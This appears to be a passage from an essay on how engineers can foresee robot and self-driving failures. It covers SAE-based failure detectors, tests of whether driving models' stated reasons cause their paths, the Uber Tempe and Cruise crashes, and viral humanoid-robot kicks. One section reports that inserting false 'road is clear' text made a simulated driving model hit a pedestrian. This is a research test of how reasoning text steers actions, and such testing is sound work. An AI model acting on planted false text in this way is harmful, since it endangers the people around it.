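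Ahmed and colleagues' detector, MIND, uses SAE features with names such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". At each step it records whether each feature is on, how much of the time it has recently been on, and how often it has been switching on and off. A weighted sum of these numbers gives a failure score, and MIND raises an alarm if the score stays above a threshold for several steps. They compared MIND with a similar detector that uses all the activations directly.

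The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a failed run higher than a successful one. Random scoring would give 0.5. The figures in brackets are the share of successful runs that set off a false alarm.

| Policy and tasks | All activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Spatial | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Object | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
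| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| π0.5, real arm, pot and lid on a stove | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| π0.5, real arm, stacking cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

On the simulated π0.5 tasks, MIND caught 99% of failures, typically 10 steps after the run had started to go wrong. The other detector caught 95%, typically after 25 steps. These alarms come long before the robot runs out of time, but most come after the failure has begun.

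The pot-lifting result shows how different that is from a forecast. Failed runs of LingBot-VLA last longer than successful ones, so Ahmed and colleagues scored only the opening part of each run to keep the detectors from just measuring run length. Most failures in this task happen after the scored part ends, once both arms have grasped the pot. Neither detector did much better than chance at using the early activations to predict whether a run would fail.

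On OpenVLA, 7% to 21% of the alarms from MIND's best version came before the failure began. Ahmed and colleagues consider this low share an advantage, because an early alarm may be a response to some harmless difference in the scene. But a correct early alarm would be the most valuable kind for a designer who wants to stop the arm before it knocks over a jar.

False alarms also matter more when a robot rarely fails. Ahmed and colleagues moved and turned objects until π0.5 failed in 30% of its simulated runs. If a household robot failed in only 2% of its runs, 1,000 runs would contain 20 failures and 980 successes. A detector that catches 99% of failures and raises a false alarm in 3% of successful runs would give about 20 correct alarms and 29 false ones.

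The results on the real arm are much weaker. The main detectors' scores are consistent with chance, partly because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left few examples of failure to learn from. In the stove task, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. It typically caught them two seconds before the operator stepped in, which would be enough time to halt an arm, but 11 failures are too few for a reliable detection rate. With the cups, the same version caught every failure on the second cup and none on the first.

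### Are the names just the analyst's stories?

People can often find a pattern in the moments when a feature is strongest, whether or not the network uses that pattern. Swann and colleagues judged 95 of 120 randomly chosen features to be interpretable, but they report that changing many features with a clear pattern had little or no predictable effect. Two SAEs may also find different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns in its subtitle that similar function doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

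Ahmed and colleagues tried to name features without relying on the analyst's imagination. They fixed a list of possible names in advance and gave a feature a name only if the name was true at least 90% of the times the feature was on. A feature that was on 200 times, for instance, could be named "gripper closing next" only if the gripper closed next in at least 180 of them. The names then had to pass again in new runs. For OpenVLA, these runs included a task that had not been used to train the SAE or choose the names. Names for both movements and states of the scene passed, while an SAE trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced none. Two SAEs that started from different random settings shared 81% to 83% of their named features.

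This answers the objection that the names are invented, but an accurately named feature may still not affect behaviour. Interventions test whether it does. Swann and colleagues strengthened a feature that is normally active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp, and the simulated robot hovered over the object without picking it up. When they strengthened a feature for carrying, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. They tried each feature on three tasks, so the results show that these effects can happen, but not how often. Ahmed and colleagues held named features for directions of movement in OpenVLA at a high value. For 12 of 14 directions, this raised the share of steps in that direction from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random features barely changed it.

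In π0.5, the same test had the opposite effect from the one the feature names suggest. Strengthening a feature named for movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the name is still right, because the feature indicates where the arm is about to go and affects movement along that axis. This defence is reasonable if an engineer only wants to read the feature, but relying on the name to steer the arm would send it the wrong way.

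The objection is strongest against explanations that combine several features. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, the network may have located the bowl wrongly or started closing the gripper too early, and an onlooker can't tell which. MIND passes its record of named features to a language model, which writes a short diagnosis. On questions about the grasp and the movement, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers agreed with the record. But its diagnosis named the right kind of failure in only 15 of 48 failed OpenVLA runs, and in 3 of the 8 stove failures that the researchers could check. In the stove task, it often confused failures to grasp the lid with failures to put it in place, because features for holding the lid had briefly switched on while the gripper was empty.

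## Whether a robot's stated reasons cause its actions

Some VLAs write out reasons before they act, so an engineer can read the network's own text instead of asking another language model to interpret its features. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a VLA that drives a car, once wrote "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane", then output a path for the car. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. A passenger who read the sentence might well credit the car with judgment. A designer could use it to predict the car's movement just before it happens. But the car may take a different path from the one described, or take the same path for another reason.

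### Two routes from the camera to the action

A reasoning VLA generates text one token at a time, and each new token depends on the images, the instruction and the tokens before it. The network then computes the action with the finished text among its inputs. If o stands for the images and other inputs, z for the text and a for the action, then

P(z, a | o) = P(z | o) · P(a | z, o)

The images appear in both factors, so they can affect the action directly or through the text. If the direct route almost entirely determines the action, the text matters as little as the planned targets did in Xie and colleagues' hierarchy, even if the text matches the action.

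The link between text and action varies between models. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two driving VLAs. Alpamayo's action expert takes in activations for both the images and the text. ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene and compresses the answers into a planning token. DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, writes a short paragraph and then computes ten actions in a single pass.

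### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that causes

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produces the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. Learning to write "the can is behind the bottle" might improve how a network represents the scene, and therefore its grasps, even if the action expert does not use the sentence. Reasoning can also be faithful but harmful, as when the text causes the arm to reach for the wrong object.

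If a robot's reasoning causes its actions, one might expect better driving to come with better reasoning. Foutter and colleagues checked this on 200 scenes with two versions of Alpamayo. One was trained only on annotated demonstrations, and the other was also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good results. An annotator judged whether the two versions' stated reasons differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then compared how far each version's path lay from the recorded one.

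The second version's steering improved most reliably in scenes where its text was also better than the first version's. But it also improved where neither text fitted the scene and the two were about equally good, and where the first version's text was better. A designer therefore can't infer better reasoning from better driving.

This is weaker evidence about causes, because nobody altered the text. Suppose both versions wrote the same text, "slow down for the bend", but the second had learned to brake more smoothly. The second version's path would be better even if the text caused the braking in both.

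### Overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right"

Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness by what happens when a researcher changes the text. Their own driving VLA writes a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre (z₃). The text is mechanistically faithful if replacing the manoeuvre with another one, z₃′, gives

P(a | do(z₃ = z₃′), o, z₁, z₂) = P(a | z₃′)

Here "do" means that the researcher sets the manoeuvre instead of letting the network generate it. The images and the earlier text don't appear on the right-hand side, so they can't affect the path once the new manoeuvre is set. A similar condition applies to changes in z₁ and z₂, after which the network regenerates the later text.

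Taken literally, this definition is too strict for a usable car. The words "turn right" don't specify how sharp the corner is, and a car that met the definition exactly would have to turn without using its cameras. A designer needs a weaker definition, in which the text determines the manoeuvre and the images determine how the car carries it out.

Suppose a car approaches a junction where it could go straight or turn right, and it generates "keep lane". A researcher replaces this with "turn right" and keeps the images and random noise the same. As controls, the researcher also tries "stay in this lane" and a string of meaningless words.

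| What the car does | What this would show |
|---|---|
| turns right after "turn right", but not after the controls | the meaning of the text can select the manoeuvre in this scene |
| keeps its lane every time | the text has no effect here, or the images outweigh it |
| drifts right without turning | the text and the images both influence the path |
| changes its path just as much after the controls | the network responds to the text but not to its meaning |
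| brakes or turns left after "turn right" | the text matters, but a reader can't foresee its effect |

Even the first outcome doesn't prove that the original words kept the car in its lane, since the images might have been enough. The researcher could test this by deleting the text. The scene also matters. If the car turned right where there was no side road, the text would have a strong and dangerous effect on its movement.

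### Why matching text isn't enough

Training a network directly on such interventions is generally impractical, so Foutter and colleagues check whether the text is consistent. They compare five pairs: the images with the description, the description with the justification, the justification with the manoeuvre, and the path with both the manoeuvre and the justification. The text passes only if all five pairs agree.

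A mechanistically faithful policy would pass this check if each stage follows the meaning of the one before. But an unfaithful policy can also pass, because a picture of a right-turn lane could separately produce the words "turn right" and a right turn.

In a driving simulator, Nguyen and colleagues found that ORION's text matched its changes of speed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance. The text affects ORION's path, but not through its meaning. The researchers took a text that had made ORION brake and inserted it at every step on an empty road, which shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by an average of 0.44 m. With its words shuffled, the text shortened the distance by almost as much, 0.43 m. Replacing the text with the word "depicts", repeated many times, shortened it by 0.85 m.

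Alpamayo 1.5's actions matched its own text less often, but they did change with the text's meaning. On an empty road, inserted text about a pedestrian or a car made it slow down, and text about accelerating made it plan to go further. With the text about a car, it had travelled 20 m less than usual after 5.9 seconds.

This influence can be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian in the path of a simulated car driven by Alpamayo 1.5 and inserted text stating that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials near the kerb and in three of four in the centre. Without the inserted text, it always stopped. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane instead. Alpamayo had learned from real video, so the text may have had more influence in the unfamiliar simulation than it would on a real road.

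### A good forecast can be a weak cause

Manalu and colleagues ran four driving VLAs on recordings of real traffic and edited the models' text. For each edit, they measured how far the path moved and subtracted how far it moved after a harmless rewording. The table gives the average result as a percentage of the change caused by blanking the cameras. ORION's figures come from a different set of recordings.

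| Model | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 7 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| AutoVLA | 26 | 17 | 10 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 14 |

ORION and AutoVLA respond more when their text is removed than when its meaning changes, while Alpamayo 1.5 does the reverse. Manalu and colleagues stress that even Alpamayo's largest response to a change in its text is only 19% of its response to blanked cameras. But a different decision should change a path less than losing the camera images does, so the 19% figure alone doesn't show that the text has a weak effect.

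They also compared the unedited text with the unedited path. When AutoVLA's text mentioned a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 66 of 74 scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5, the figure was 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's text is therefore the better forecast of direction, although its meaning has less influence on the path. Part of Alpamayo's poor result may come from the measure, because a car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up on the right.

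In the scene with the stopped truck, Manalu and colleagues erased the truck from the images and ran Alpamayo 1.5 again. The new text gave a reason to nudge left, but the path stayed about the same. In all their tests of this kind, the new text stopped mentioning the erased object, so the text does respond to the images, but the path didn't always match the text.

### Which words move a robot arm

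In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of objects in DeepThinkVLA's text. They used ten simulated tasks that share one scene, so the picture alone doesn't determine what the robot should do. Each row of the table covers 600 episodes.

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| correct | the robot's own | 97.3% |
| correct | wrong objects inserted | 76.5% |
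| wrong objects | the robot's own, from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| wrong objects | correct text inserted | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, inserting the correct text raised success by 47.8 percentage points, with gains on all ten tasks. The text therefore influences what the arm does, at least in this scene. Before the run, Trinh and colleagues predicted that the correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal. The actual gap was 38 points, so the text alone doesn't determine the arm's goal.

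Naming the wrong object may matter mainly when that object is present. Trinh and colleagues looked at five episodes with altered text in which the robot had to turn on a stove. The robot failed in the two where the text named cream cheese, which was on the table, and succeeded in the three where the text named something absent.

Among other changes, they also shuffled the sentences, reversed direction words and inserted random words. Replacing object names did the most damage. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *When Reasoning Helps Action* that, in an earlier version of the study, the actions were sensitive to object names but not to the order of steps, spatial terms or coherence. An engineer who corrected "left" to "right" in this robot's text might therefore see no change in its actions.

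Replacing names lowered success by only 3 to 6 points on tasks where the picture determines more of the goal. This may explain why Karnik and colleagues found no clear effect when they tested DeepThinkVLA. Over the same 100 episodes, it succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 87% with wrong objects, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. A loss of a few points could easily go undetected in a test of that size.

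### Correcting the text

Karnik and colleagues built TRUST, a system that tries to correct a VLA's reasoning while the VLA is writing it. A separate network looks at the images and the unfinished text and estimates the chance that the finished text will be correct. If the chance is too low, TRUST takes the ten likeliest next tokens and changes the probability p of each token w:

new probability ∝ p(w) · exp(β(g(w) − ḡ))

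Here g(w) is the network's score for the text with that token added, ḡ is the average score of the ten, and β sets how strongly the score affects the token's weight. With β = 15, the value used for driving, a score 0.1 above average multiplies a token's weight by about 4.5.

According to an AI judge, TRUST raised the share of correct texts from Alpamayo 1.5 from 75.9% to 90.0%. Collisions fell from 46 to 32 in 300 difficult simulated drives but rose slightly in the easier ones. Across all 888 drives, they fell from 144 to 136, which could be chance. Karnik and colleagues picked the difficult drives because the uncorrected car strayed far from the recorded path in them, so some might have gone better on a second attempt even without TRUST.

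TRUST raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about whether the gripper was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the robot's success rate over 1,509 episodes barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%. Karnik and colleagues therefore distinguish correctability (whether a system can fix the text) from actionability (whether the fix changes behaviour in the intended direction).

They also checked how the gripper moved after DeepThinkVLA's uncorrected text described an upcoming grasp or release. It moved the right way in 9.0% of cases, the wrong way in 14.9%, and by no more than 2 mm in the rest. Some of the cases with little or no movement may not be failures to follow the text, since an arm can need several action chunks to reach an object before it grasps. The wrong movements are harder to explain if the text controls the gripper.

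### Making the actions fit the text

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, leave the text alone and choose actions that fit it. Their robot writes a plan such as picking up the soup, and a special marker then switches the network from text to movement. The plans were all correct on one set of familiar tasks, and most failures came from the movements. Their method works as follows:

1. The VLA generates several possible action sequences for the current plan.
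2. A simulator predicts the outcome of each one.
3. A vision-language model compares the outcomes with the plan.
4. The robot carries out the sequence that fits best.

This method raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and did up to 15% better than earlier methods on new combinations of skills. It also makes the plan a cause of the robot's actions, though from outside the network, because a different plan would lead to a different choice. But it works only if at least one candidate fits the plan and the simulator predicts that candidate's outcome correctly. In a real kitchen, a learned world model might have to replace the simulator, and such models often show a missed grasp as a success.

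Foutter and colleagues instead trained their driving VLA to produce consistent text, rewarding it for accurate paths and for agreement between the five pairs. A learned critic estimates the probability c that each pair agrees, and the reward includes the sum of log c. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is −0.5. If one falls to 0.1, the sum is −2.7, so a single contradiction lowers the reward a lot.

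The table shows results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany, after training in the United States.

| Training | Path error | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reward for the path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Reward for the path and consistency | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Consistency improved by 18 percentage points over rewarding the path alone, while the path error rose by about 4%. However, the critic learned from labels by Google's Gemini model, and Gemini also graded the results, so the VLA may partly have learned to write text that Gemini tends to accept. Gemini agreed with most human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the pair, so its grades aren't arbitrary. But even perfect grades would only measure consistency, which can't establish that the text causes the path.

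Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The text and path both responded appropriately to the hazard in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is two scenes.

### When a designer may rely on the text

A designer can use a robot's text to predict its actions without knowing whether the text causes them, if trials have shown how often the two agree in similar scenes. AutoVLA's statements about left and right meet this condition on the recordings that Manalu and colleagues used, but the agreement may not hold in an unfamiliar scene.

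Anyone who wants to correct a robot by editing its text also needs to know whether the edit will work as intended. That requires tests like the one with "turn right", with a harmless rewording as a control, in scenes where either action is possible. Each kind of statement needs its own tests, since Alpamayo 1.5 slows down for text about obstacles but often doesn't go the way its text indicates. As with patching, results for one version may not hold for another. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, inserted text had three to five times as much effect on Alpamayo 1.5 as on the earlier Alpamayo-R1.

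Reliable text would mostly help a designer foresee the manoeuvre or the target, not the exact movement. A designer who reads "stop" still doesn't know how many metres the car will need. If the text does control the car, one false sentence can cause a collision, so the car also needs an emergency brake that uses its own sensors and takes no input from the text.

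## Accident reports and public incidents

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a modified Volvo whose own emergency braking system was off, because Uber's software disabled it whenever the software was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, got a summary of the car's data from Uber and a playback of its sensor recordings. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* uses them to trace the crash through each stage of the software.

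### Six seconds in Tempe

The first stage detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It tracked each object and labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The software then assigned the object a goal based on its label. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. The software predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or steering.

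Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as standing still. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing, but it could predict a path from the person's speed if the label stayed the same.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
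| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | unknown | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

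The perception stage detected the woman in plenty of time but never labelled her as a pedestrian. That error alone need not have killed her. If she walked at 1.4 metres a second, she moved about 4 metres sideways in the first three seconds, roughly the width of a lane. A line through her successive positions would have led into the car's path, whatever the label. But the software discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so she seemed to be standing still again. When a label lasted long enough for the software to assign her a goal, that goal was to travel along the lane. The fatal failure arose because the prediction stage relied on stable labels and the perception stage kept changing them.

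The right label might not have been enough either. The NTSB writes that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

### The second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds, it calculated that the object was fully in the car's lane, and steering around it was no longer possible. The software then suppressed braking for one second.

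Uber added this one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that required the car to brake harder than 7 m/s² or change its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. During the delay, the software would check the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator would take over. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision within those limits, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently, but it would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

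A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that a correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact could have prevented the crash without any emergency braking. The car was then about 50 m from the woman and travelling at 45 mph. Within Uber's limits, the braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, during which the car would have covered 26 m. It would then have needed another 16 m to stop, or 42 m in all. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 m away and needed about 39 m to stop.

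The delay made the impact worse. After the crash, Uber removed it and let the braking force change four times as fast. With those settings, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 20 and 25 mph, assuming the same maximum force.

The operator was the main safeguard, and she was looking at her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and finds that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. These findings are compatible with the account of the software, which created the danger that the operator was supposed to deal with.

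Uber later replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software. According to Uber, the new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, but it had many other changes too, so the replay doesn't show which one made the difference. The replay also tested the software on a crash that Uber's engineers already knew about.

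An engineer could have foreseen this failure without looking inside a neural network. The rules about goals, earlier positions and braking were design choices, and the engineer could have asked how they would handle a moving object whose label kept changing. The timeline doesn't show why the label kept changing, and finding out would have required studying the classifier itself.

### A car that moved off again in San Francisco

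On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, then hit her too. The driverless car stopped, then moved off with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the first collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car then failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got its own position wrong. As a result, it carried on instead of making an emergency stop.

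Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, because it clears the lane, but it is terrible if someone is under the car. The software needed an accurate description of the collision to respond correctly, and its description was wrong. In Tempe, by contrast, the errors began with the first detection. A designer who tested how well Cruise's car detected pedestrians on the road ahead could have got excellent results without learning what it would do with a person beneath it. Fox Business doesn't separate the effects of the three errors, so it is unclear whether correcting just one would have been enough.

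The evidence also came to light in a less reliable way. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, according to the regulator, the company hadn't disclosed in a meeting the next morning that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. In Smith (2024), a commentary on the firm's report, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and that the report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. The safety engineer Philip Koopman based his analysis, Koopman (2024), on that report and on Exponent's 86-page technical review, which was published with redactions. None of this makes the three errors Exponent identified doubtful, but outsiders can check them less easily than the Tempe timeline.

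### If one network had been driving

Investigators could build the Tempe timeline because Uber's software passed labels and predicted paths from one stage to the next, and the car recorded them. A car driven by a single network might leave no such record, and investigators couldn't assume that any written explanations it produced reflected what had caused the car's path.

They could still experiment, for example by erasing the pedestrian from the recorded images, as Manalu and colleagues did with a truck. If the path stayed the same without her, she had no influence on it. This works only if the company kept the sensor data, the exact version of the network and the random noise from which the network computed the path. A company that often updates its models would therefore need to archive every version it puts on the road.

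### Two kicks on video

Viewers had only short videos to judge from when humanoid robots kicked a boy and an engineer in China in 2026. On 1 June, a robot in a clown wig was performing martial arts at a botanical garden in Urumqi when it spun round and kicked a boy in the stomach. He doubled over but wasn't seriously hurt. *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, states that the park's manager was operating the robot. *新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任*, by the Hong Kong journalist 林, attributes that information to the boy's parent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Humanoid Robot Identified as Likely Unitree G1 Reportedly Kicked Boy* (2026), the exact cause of the kick "was not established".

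Someone posted the video under the title "Robot goes rogue and kicks child". NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) quotes one viewer who wrote, "That robot knew exactly what it was doing." The viewer also wrote that "Terminator movies were right", so the comment may be partly a joke. Another blamed the boy for standing there, and a third complained of never having seen such robots work "as they were intended", which implies that the kick was a malfunction. Most of the Chinese comments in 自由時報 are about how hard the kick was, the missing barrier and whether the parents should have kept the boy further away.

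Some people attributed feelings to the robot without believing it had any. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, describes laughing at "the robot's embarrassment and shame", then adds that the robot felt neither and that the shame belonged to its handlers. The park also joked about the incident, posting a video of the robot with a note on its chest that began "I was wrong!" The caption, written in the robot's voice, called it the culprit who had accidentally kicked the child. Whether or not the park intended it, the joke blamed the robot instead of the person who was said to be operating it.

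The other video shows a demonstration in Shaoxing on 7 September. According to adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026), an engineer started the robot's program, and seconds later the robot kicked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged another movement and picked up the control, and the robot finished with something like a martial arts bow. Some people called the kick an "ataque", or attack, which is understandable because it knocked away the device that controlled the robot. The article points out that the footage doesn't show that the robot had any intention of its own.

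News reports disagree about the order of events and about whether the developers gave a cause. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* reports that the engineer dodged the first kick and lost the control to the second, and that neither the authorities nor the developers had announced a cause. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) reports that the developers blamed either a fault in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor. Even if that is accurate, the developers had not yet determined which fault was responsible.

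Another possibility is that the robot was performing a routine, as the bow suggests, and the engineer was standing in its way. Something similar happened in March 2026 at a shopping centre in Linyi, where a robot hit a boy who had crossed a safety line during a martial arts show. In *机器人表演伤人，谁该负责？*, the financial journalist 胡 (2026) quotes the rental company as saying that the robot could not promptly interrupt a performance after receiving a command. If the Shaoxing robot worked the same way, its leg would have swung through the same arc with nobody there. The developers could check this by running the program again on an empty floor.

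These videos therefore provide very little evidence about learned control. A neural network may have kept either robot balanced, but a person or a stored routine may have selected the kick. A designer of a robot like π0.7 can mainly learn from them that people will stand too close to it.

### What one accident can prove

Investigators can use a good log to establish how one accident happened. The log can also show that a flaw is serious enough to kill someone, which an average success rate cannot, and it gives designers a new scene to test. Of the four things a designer may want to foresee, accident records help most with the kind of failure. But that help comes after someone has been hurt, and Wiener worried that people would understand their machines too late.

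Accident reports alone can't show how often a failure happens. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, from September 2016 to March 2018, but the list doesn't include the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a rate. In 33 of the 37, another vehicle ran into Uber's. Uber's car struck something in only two, a bent bollard and a parked car, and the operator was steering when it hit the parked car. Someone predicting the next accident from this list would have expected a rear-end collision.

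Accident records also leave out the occasions when the same flaw did no harm. Uber's software may have discarded the positions of many objects whose labels changed, harmlessly, because those objects weren't crossing the road. An engineer could search the logs of uneventful drives for such cases and estimate how often they occur. This would be more useful for forecasting than waiting for another crash, but it works only for known flaws.

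Public incidents are an even less representative sample, because people hear mainly about those with a striking video or an angry parent. In November 2025, a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and knocked out four teeth. The incident attracted wide attention only the following August, when 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) covered it. The museum blamed the operator for misjudging the safe distance and operating the robot incorrectly. The kick in Urumqi, which did much less damage, was reported around the world within days.

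### Whether logs remove the language of intention

The NTSB had far more information than anyone watching the kicks, and its report still uses psychological words. It says the software "predicts its goals", meaning the goals of an object on the road, and "recognized an emergency situation". Elsewhere it mentions possible "misjudgment" by the system. A reader can replace the first two phrases with descriptions of a mechanism. A goal was a labelled direction of travel, and recognising an emergency meant calculating that avoiding a collision would take more braking or steering than the design allowed. Nobody can do the same for "knew exactly what it was doing", because nothing in the video would make the phrase more precise.

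In Tempe, Uber's software predicted the behaviour of road users by assigning them goals, a crude version of Dennett's intentional stance. It failed when the woman had a goal that wasn't on its list. Someone who predicts a robot's behaviour by guessing its goals can make the same mistake.

People still use loose language after the mechanism behind an incident is published. Fox Business explains the three errors that Exponent found, then calls the Cruise car a "rogue driver-less vehicle". The poster of the Urumqi video also used the word "rogue", but gave no explanation of the incident. In both cases, "rogue" may mean little more than "out of control".

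A former robot rental company employee, who knew such robots well, reacted differently. He told 胡 in an interview that his first thought on hearing about the girl in Xiangyang was that a human had caused the accident. That fits the claim that opacity prompts people to see a mind, but he is one person, and his old job had taught him to think about operators and barriers. The comments on the kicks are also a poor sample, because journalists picked them for being memorable. Investigators, journalists and viewers were also writing about different events for different purposes. Testing whether a missing explanation makes people see intention would require showing the same movement to people who have the explanation and people who don't.

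## Experiments on what makes people see intention in a machine

People can see intention in things that have no face, limbs or voice. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed three groups of women undergraduates a film lasting about two and a half minutes. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle move around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel made the film by moving cardboard shapes a short distance between exposures. Each group watched it twice.

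| Viewers | Film | Instruction | Saw living beings or people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | forwards | write down what happened | 33 |
| 36 | forwards | treat the movements as the actions of persons and answer ten questions | 36 |
| 44 | backwards | answer four of the questions | 42 |

The first group is the most informative, because nobody had suggested to these viewers that the shapes were people. Only one of them described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she eventually called the large triangle "he". Nineteen wrote a connected story. In the second group, 35 of 36 viewers described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and 33 thought the circle went into the house for protection. Half of them wrote that two men were fighting over a woman.

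The experiment shows that human form isn't necessary, but it doesn't show that movement alone is enough. Heider and Simmel had planned a fight, a chase and an escape, and the rectangle looks like a house. They had no film in which the shapes moved at random. The closest comparison was the reversed film, which kept the same shapes and paths. Nearly everyone still saw people in it, but the stories varied much more. One viewer wrote about a man imprisoned by Fate, another about parents arguing over a child. The order of events therefore seems to influence which story people see. The figure of 42 out of 44 is weaker evidence that viewers would have seen people without prompting, because Heider and Simmel asked them what kind of person each shape was.

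Someone can write that a triangle is angry without believing it can feel anger, as people do with cartoons. According to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, many researchers have continued to use the original film, so a good deal of later work depends on one carefully plotted example.

### Why an unpredictable machine might seem to have a mind

Heider later wrote that the film is "a chaos of juxtaposed items" if viewers see only movements, and that it becomes orderly once they see motives. This search for order is central to a theory that the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007. The theory explains when people anthropomorphize, or attribute human characteristics, such as intentions or feelings, to something that isn't human.

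*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) sets out the theory's three factors. The first is knowledge of humans. People know far more about themselves and each other than about robots, so they use humans as the default model for unfamiliar things. A face or a human way of moving makes this more likely, and learning about the thing makes it less likely. The second is the need for social contact, since lonely people humanize pets and gadgets more. The third is the need to understand, predict and control one's surroundings.

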